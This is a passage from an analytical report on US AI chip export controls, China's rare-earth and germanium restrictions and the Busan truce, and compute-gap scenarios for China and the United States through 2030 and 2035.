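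One of their cases shows that American pressure can backfire too. In December 2024 BIS put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, on the Entity List. Apple and other customers cancelled large orders, and Wingtech raised cash by agreeing to sell its electronics assembly business to Luxshare, another Chinese company. The deal made Apple even more dependent on a Chinese manufacturer, and Wingtech still owned Nexperia.

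### From licences to a worldwide rule

Beijing became much bolder after 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it restricted seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Kallas (2025), in *China’s Mineral Monopoly Demands Renewing the Development Finance Corporation*, reported that by July American carmakers were preparing to shut down production lines. Restrictions on 17 critical minerals were in force by then. Hendrix (2025), in *China, Mineral Coercion, and US National Security Risks*, traces the restrictions to the dispute over technology but attributes their expansion to the tariffs.

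Beijing went further on 9 October 2025, with rules that would require companies anywhere in the world to get a Chinese licence before shipping a foreign-made magnet, or a product containing one, across a border if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1% of the value of its materials. A machine with $1,000 of materials would need a licence if $1 of that was Chinese terbium. Nearly all such magnets contain one of the two metals, and China refines almost all of both.

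China's 0.1% rule, like the American foreign direct product rule, covers goods that never pass through the country that wrote it. In 2022 Goujon said that China wanted this kind of power but that its tools were "not even close" to matching the American ones. Goujon and colleagues doubt that Beijing could enforce the 0.1% rule everywhere, but they think it may not have to, since threatening to enforce it against selected companies could be enough to get what it wants.

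So far the rule has remained a threat. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, their governments agreed to the Busan truce, and China suspended two sets of restrictions. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on Oct. 9* (2025) and *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025) give the original dates. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) report the extensions.

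| Chinese measure | Suspended from | First end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 rules, including the 0.1% rule | 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 9 November 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The October suspension covers only measures announced that month, so it did not lift the April 2025 licensing requirements for seven rare earths. Beijing also did not abolish the suspended rules. Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026) stresses this, especially for the rules that apply to foreign goods.

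### What Beijing loses by retaliating

China retaliated far more forcefully in 2025 than in 2023, although Rhodium had expected its weak economy to restrain it. Goujon and colleagues still see serious economic weaknesses in 2026, including a home market that cannot absorb what Chinese factories make. Beijing probably had less to gain from restraint once American tariffs were hitting its exports anyway.

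Restricting mineral exports can also benefit China. The Swedish National China Centre (2025) notes that export controls keep prices lower at home and higher abroad, which favours manufacturers in China. A Chinese magnet maker may therefore gain from a restriction even if a Chinese refiner loses some sales. The 2022 argument included the lost exports but not this gain.

China also dominates many intermediate goods made from these minerals, as Gormley, Boullenois and Melton (2026) point out in *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining*, so new mines alone would not end foreign buyers' dependence on China. But Chinese firms earn significant revenue from intermediate goods, so banning their export does more damage in China than banning exports of the minerals. For this reason, analysts at the consultancy Trivium China find Beijing's behaviour harder to predict for intermediate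 goods.

### How germanium reaches the data centre

Zinc producers recover tiny amounts of germanium as a by-product. Their output depends mainly on demand for zinc, so a higher germanium price does little to increase supply quickly. Germanium is essential to the core of optical fibre, the glass thread that carries data as pulses of light. AI data centres use a lot of fibre because a single rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much as a rack of ordinary servers.

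China makes about 79% of the world's germanium. If it cuts exports, fibre makers elsewhere have to compete for what remains, cable becomes scarce and data centres may open late. A country could have all the AI chips it wants and still be unable to connect them. Goujon and colleagues object to assessing risk one mineral at a time because the germanium market is tiny, but construction costing hundreds of billions of dollars depends on it.

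This chain of events has not yet fully happened. American companies built data centres faster even as China's germanium exports fell. The outright ban on sales to the United States lasted eleven months before the truce suspended it. Nobody knows how fibre makers would cope if supplies were cut off for several years.

Data-centre companies could also help to pay for germanium production outside China. A small network of producers already exists in the United States, Canada and Belgium. Goujon and colleagues suggest that buyers commit in advance to buy its output and that governments guarantee a minimum price, so that new plants could survive if cheap Chinese germanium returned to the market.

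### How fast can buyers diversify?

Rhodium was right in 2022 that every cut-off would drive buyers to look elsewhere, but new suppliers take a long time to start producing. Goujon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open on average. A project launched in response to the April 2025 restrictions would therefore start producing around 2033. They expect China to keep substantial leverage until at least 2030, however well diversification goes.

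Ore from new mines still has to be refined, and China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals. It has also accounted for about 90% of the growth in world supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths since 2020, so the world became more dependent on China while governments were promising to reduce that dependence. Chinese factories are the biggest customers for many of these materials, which gives investors a reason to build new refineries in China too.

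Beijing can also target the new suppliers. In June 2026, during the truce, it put the American companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export blacklist. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Pentagon is a major investor in MP Materials and had updated its own list of Chinese military companies two weeks earlier. It is unclear whether China will punish firms in other countries that supply the two companies.

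Rhodium's comparison with Russian energy led it to overestimate how quickly buyers could replace Chinese rare earths. Europe could buy gas from other countries that already produced it, but few producers outside China have refined rare earths to spare.

### Can allies deter Beijing together?

By the end of 2026 Rhodium no longer treated retaliation as a minor matter. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Goujon and Ben Reynolds expect Washington to muddle along between a deal with China and strict enforcement of the chip controls. Their reasons include fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology figures in the White House.

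The threat of Chinese retaliation seems to make American policy less consistent without stopping new controls. Days before Trump left to meet Xi in November, BIS issued what Goujon and Reynolds call its biggest technology control of his second term. Beijing extended both suspensions that same month.

Goujon and colleagues propose a collective deterrent in their favourable scenario for 2035. The United States and its partners would jointly raise tariffs on the Chinese goods they most urgently need to source elsewhere, and give one another easier market access. They would also agree on a further tariff that takes effect automatically if China uses critical inputs as a weapon.

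The tariff is meant to stop Beijing from pressuring countries one at a time. In January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan alone and with immediate effect, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A country in that position may prefer a quiet deal to a long dispute, and its allies may prefer to stay out of it. An automatic tariff commits them all in advance to respond. China's economic weakness did not hold Beijing back in 2025, but it would then be a disadvantage, because China relies on exports and has much to lose if its main customers raise tariffs together.

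The trigger would be hard to define because China often works through licences, and its officials can leave an application unanswered for months without refusing it. The allies would have to agree on when a delay becomes coercion while their own factories were running short, and a tariff would not supply the missing metal.

Goujon and colleagues admit that the allies are not working together well, partly because of American trade disputes with them. In their unfavourable scenario, China wins concessions on export controls by threatening to restrict minerals, and Washington lowers its tariffs on China as part of a deal. Companies then have little reason to move production out of China, and China's leverage grows. The current suspensions expire in January 2027, when the allies will almost certainly have no such tariff in place.

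## Whether the controls hold back Chinese AI

The risk of retaliation is part of what the export controls cost. Their benefit depends on how far they limit the computing power that Chinese firms can use for AI. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds measure this with the compute gap:

compute gap = AI computing power installed in the United States / AI computing power available to Chinese firms

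The lower half of the ratio adds together chips made in China, American chips sold there under licence, smuggled chips, and chips in other countries' data centres that Chinese firms rent over the internet. If the United States has 120 units of computing power and Chinese firms can use 20, the gap is 6x. If Washington cuts off 10 of China's 20, the gap doubles to 12x even if the United States builds no new data centres.

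A country can be far behind in compute but only slightly behind in model quality, because better methods make up for some of the missing chips. The gap in everyday use of AI differs from both, since many customers will accept a slightly worse model if it costs much less.

### Three assumptions from 2023

Goujon and Kleinhans found that Washington based the October 2023 rules on three assumptions: that allies and industry would eventually cooperate, that time and innovation favoured the United States, and that diplomacy would contain the escalation with an economically insecure China.

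Allies and companies have mostly complied under pressure. Washington has made some trade deals, including one with Malaysia in 2025, conditional on the other country aligning with its export controls. Goujon and colleagues call these tactics ad hoc and expect them to work less well once China can offer AI chips in large numbers. The Netherlands and Japan also don't seem to share the American view, since Congress would otherwise have little need for the MATCH Act.

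The trust in diplomacy looks least justified. Three US cabinet members visited China in the months before the 2023 rules, and the two governments set up a working group on export controls. Goujon and Kleinhans thought that faith in such guardrails "may be premature", and China's rare-earth restrictions of 2025 proved them right. The Busan truce showed that talks can pause an escalation, but its latest extension lasts only two months.

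It is harder to say whether time favours the United States, because the gaps in compute and model quality have moved in opposite directions.

### Money and electricity

Goujon and colleagues report that American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power in April 2025 and China 15%. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

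The controls explain only part of why Chinese AI firms are behind. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs also lack capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese firms would probably be well behind even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

Chinese AI firms will not lack electricity. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts (GW) of data centres running American hardware, more than twice what the United States could. Much of this power would come from coal plants that now stand idle more than half the time. But Huawei's main AI system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so 280 GW of data centres with Chinese chips would do only as much computing as about 110 GW with American ones. That would still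 match the American total, so chips are the real limit. Inefficient chips will hurt Chinese firms more abroad, where power is scarcer.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 tests. Every model that advanced the frontier in that time was American. Yet Goujon and colleagues give both sides the same score for AI models, 2.7.

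The scores come from an index that covers eight layers of technology, from raw materials to apps, and runs from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). It compares China with the "G7+", which is the G7, the rest of the EU and six other partners. In effect, Goujon and colleagues multiply each side's market share by four, so a 98% share scores 3.9. They then average the product scores to get a score for each sublayer, and average the sublayer scores to get one for each layer.

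Reliable market shares don't exist for AI models, so the authors use test results and downloads of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, against 31% for American ones. That share scores only 1.6, so if both measures count equally, China must have scored about 3.8 on the tests, where a model several months behind still gets nearly full marks. The tie therefore combines a small American lead in quality with a Chinese lead in downloads. Neither measure counts the use of closed models, which nobody can download.

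Other sources from 2026 agree that the American lead is small, but their estimates differ. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford study saying China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". *US vs China*, an online compilation, gives the Stanford figure for March 2026 as 2.7 percentage points on the Arena leaderboard, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. Chan put the lag at several months or more. Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, and everyday questions may not separate good models from the best ones. Chan also considered code and long tasks that models do on their own, where the American lead is clearer.

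The US has several times China's computing power but is only months ahead in AI. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that many companies share the US compute. The group put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5-10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. The amount a single project can use is what matters, so China could catch up by concentrating its chips.

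Chinese labs also save compute. Moonshot AI reportedly made training about 25% more efficient with a change to its Kimi K3 model. Labs can use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, to avoid much of the cost of developing one from scratch. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) discussed the argument, popular after DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model, that such efficiency undermines the case for chip controls.

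DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States lies mainly in compute. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. Liang was raising money and so had a reason to stress the shortage, but Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said much the same. American labs can also adopt efficient methods and run them on more chips.

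The small gap in quality between Chinese and American models does not show that the controls have failed. Some Chinese labs have trained on rented or smuggled American chips, and some have distilled American models. Goujon and colleagues say it is hard to know how much of China's progress depends on these methods.

### Chinese models on American chips

Beijing wants AI in over 70% of China's economy by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The targets are vague, but running AI on close to that scale takes a lot of computing power. The controls could therefore slow adoption within China even if Chinese models stay near the frontier.

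The controls do much less to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. A foreign company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware. The crypto exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending routine work to cheap Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure hosts these models. The compute gap doesn't capture this, because an American data centre counts as American compute even when it runs a Chinese model.

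Among the world's 20 most popular AI apps in June 2026, Chinese apps had nearly as many monthly users as American ones, at 1.3 billion compared with about 1.4 billion. But among the top 20 AI websites, Chinese sites had about 1 billion visits, while Western sites had more than 15 billion.

### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is customs data, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

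The mismatch alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because ordinary servers can legally take the same route. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is what AI servers cost. Large-scale smuggling therefore looks likely, although the data cannot confirm the 1.5 GW figure.

Washington has also changed its policy on legal sales. In spring 2025 it effectively banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet the export rules, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank. The administration reversed the ban later that year, which security experts and former Trump officials called "a strategic misstep" in a protest letter quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). The government has since licensed sales of the H200, which has the same processor design as the H100 and more memory. The H100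 scores more than three times the performance limit BIS set in 2023.

A licensed chip sold to a Chinese firm can narrow the compute gap both by adding to China's compute and by reducing America's. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build data centres. When chips are that scarce, selling one to a Chinese firm may leave an American firm with one fewer.

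Remote access to chips abroad may be the largest legal way around the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that Chinese firms rent computing power abroad equal to 1 million H100s, and that this will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, Rhodium's low estimate for China's output in 2027 was 1.2 million Ascend chips. Huawei's latest Ascend still lags the H100, according to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute.

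Goujon and Kleinhans anticipated this problem. They called the 2023 ban on Chinese companies setting up their own data centres abroad with restricted chips a "seedling" of wider controls on renting. Those wider controls took three years to develop. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework to concentrate the computing power for training large models in the United States and trusted countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

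In November 2026 BIS finally restricted Chinese AI developers' access to American chips in overseas data centres. The same rule tightened limits on Chinese chip designers' access to foreign foundries and added licence requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists them as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

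The market reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. But they add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### What policy could change by 2030

Goujon and Reynolds modelled two paths. In the transactional one, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big US cloud companies. In the strict one, Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap in 2030 also depends on how many AI chips China can make:

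| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output is weak | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement multiplies the gap by 3.4 (17 divided by 5) if Chinese output is weak, but by only 1.7 if it is strong. By this measure, American policy matters about twice as much when Chinese output is weak.

Under a deal, Chinese firms have computing power worth 20% of the American total if domestic chip output is weak and 33% if it is strong. Under strict enforcement, they have 6% or 20%. Enforcement therefore removes about 13 or 14 percentage points in either case, assuming the American total stays the same. That loss changes the ratio of American to Chinese computing power more when Chinese firms have little else. Strong domestic output adds about as much as enforcement removes, so SMIC's yields and China's supply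 of high-bandwidth memory could matter as much as Washington's decisions.

Policy takes effect faster than new factories do. Under a deal, the gap peaks at 7x in 2027. Strict enforcement would double it from 6x to 12x that year, leaving Chinese firms with about 40% less computing power than under a deal.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

How much 2027 matters depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Labs already use models to write code and help with research. Goujon and Reynolds think models that can build their successors without people may be close. They ask whether such models would give the leading country a decisive advantage or change things gradually.

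Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leads the camp that thinks the United States has only a short time to use its lead. Anthropic argues that democracies already have the tools they need and should "avoid squandering" their advantage by helping China catch up. This camp also thinks AI that builds AI could be dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast it is developed. The United States could then safely slow down only if China did too, and the camp sees strict controls as a way to make that happen.

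In the other camp, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies see recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to develop its own chips, while selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology and give Washington leverage over them. Both camps have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

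Rhodium Group wrote in its 2022 note that the dependence argument "requires restraint". If Washington put too many Chinese technology firms under the foreign direct product rule, American companies would lose the customers they were meant to keep. Four years of new rules and blacklistings have made Huang's case harder to believe, because Chinese buyers now have good reason to expect that any supply could stop. Goujon and colleagues think Beijing will pursue self-reliance regardless of how quickly Washington restricts sales.

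Renting chips to Chinese firms creates a more useful dependence than selling them, because a cloud company can end a rental contract if the politics change, while a firm that bought an H200 keeps it. Goujon and Reynolds' transactional scenario relies on that ability to cut off access. It works only if Washington also closes the unregulated routes, since Chinese firms could otherwise avoid the supervised clouds.

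### From freezing factories to defending a lead

In 2022 Rhodium described an American attempt to freeze China's chip industry. By August 2026 Goujon and colleagues were calling it a "fiction" that controls on tools can hold Chinese AI production at one level. The word appears in their favourable scenario for 2035, in which the United States and its partners drop that aim and instead defend a lead in "total accessible compute". In their unfavourable scenario, Washington still believes a freeze can work and turns out to be wrong.

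This is less of a reversal than it sounds, since the 2022 note described Washington's aim. The new measure does address a weakness in the old one. SMIC could stay at 7nm for years while adding production lines, and Chinese labs could rent better chips abroad. Washington would then learn little from a frozen process node about how much AI China can train or run.

The two scenarios for 2035 show how much the authors think is at stake. Each cell gives the G7+ score first and China's second:

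| Layer | 2026 | 2035, favourable | 2035, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |

In the favourable scenario, the compute gap grows until Chinese models are no longer good enough to justify choosing them for their lower price. In the unfavourable one, China raises its share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 7nm and below from 7% to 25%, which gives it enough chips to run adequate models everywhere. American developers still have slightly better models, but no sudden breakthrough makes their lead decisive. Goujon and colleagues present these futures as choices, not forecasts, and the scores follow from the assumptions they chose.

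Outside experts broadly agree that the controls have delayed China. Feith says they have helped widen the gap between American and Chinese chips. By his account, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants targeted restrictions combined with sustained investment in innovation. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise pairs controls with building more at home and with partners, both of which can widen the compute gap because it is a ratio.

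Critics doubt that the delay was worth the drawbacks of the controls. ITIF argues that American chip companies need world markets to pay for their next products. The Cipher Brief says the controls have produced a separate Chinese ecosystem whose progress depends less and less on how much hardware it has. The claim about hardware is hard to reconcile with the effort Chinese firms put into renting and smuggling American chips.

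American Action Forum raises a more practical objection, that enforcers cannot track AI chips effectively at scale and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. This is a serious problem for a policy of defending a lead in accessible compute, because strict enforcement brings that lead to 12x in 2027 only if BIS can find the smuggled chips and cloud companies can identify their real customers.
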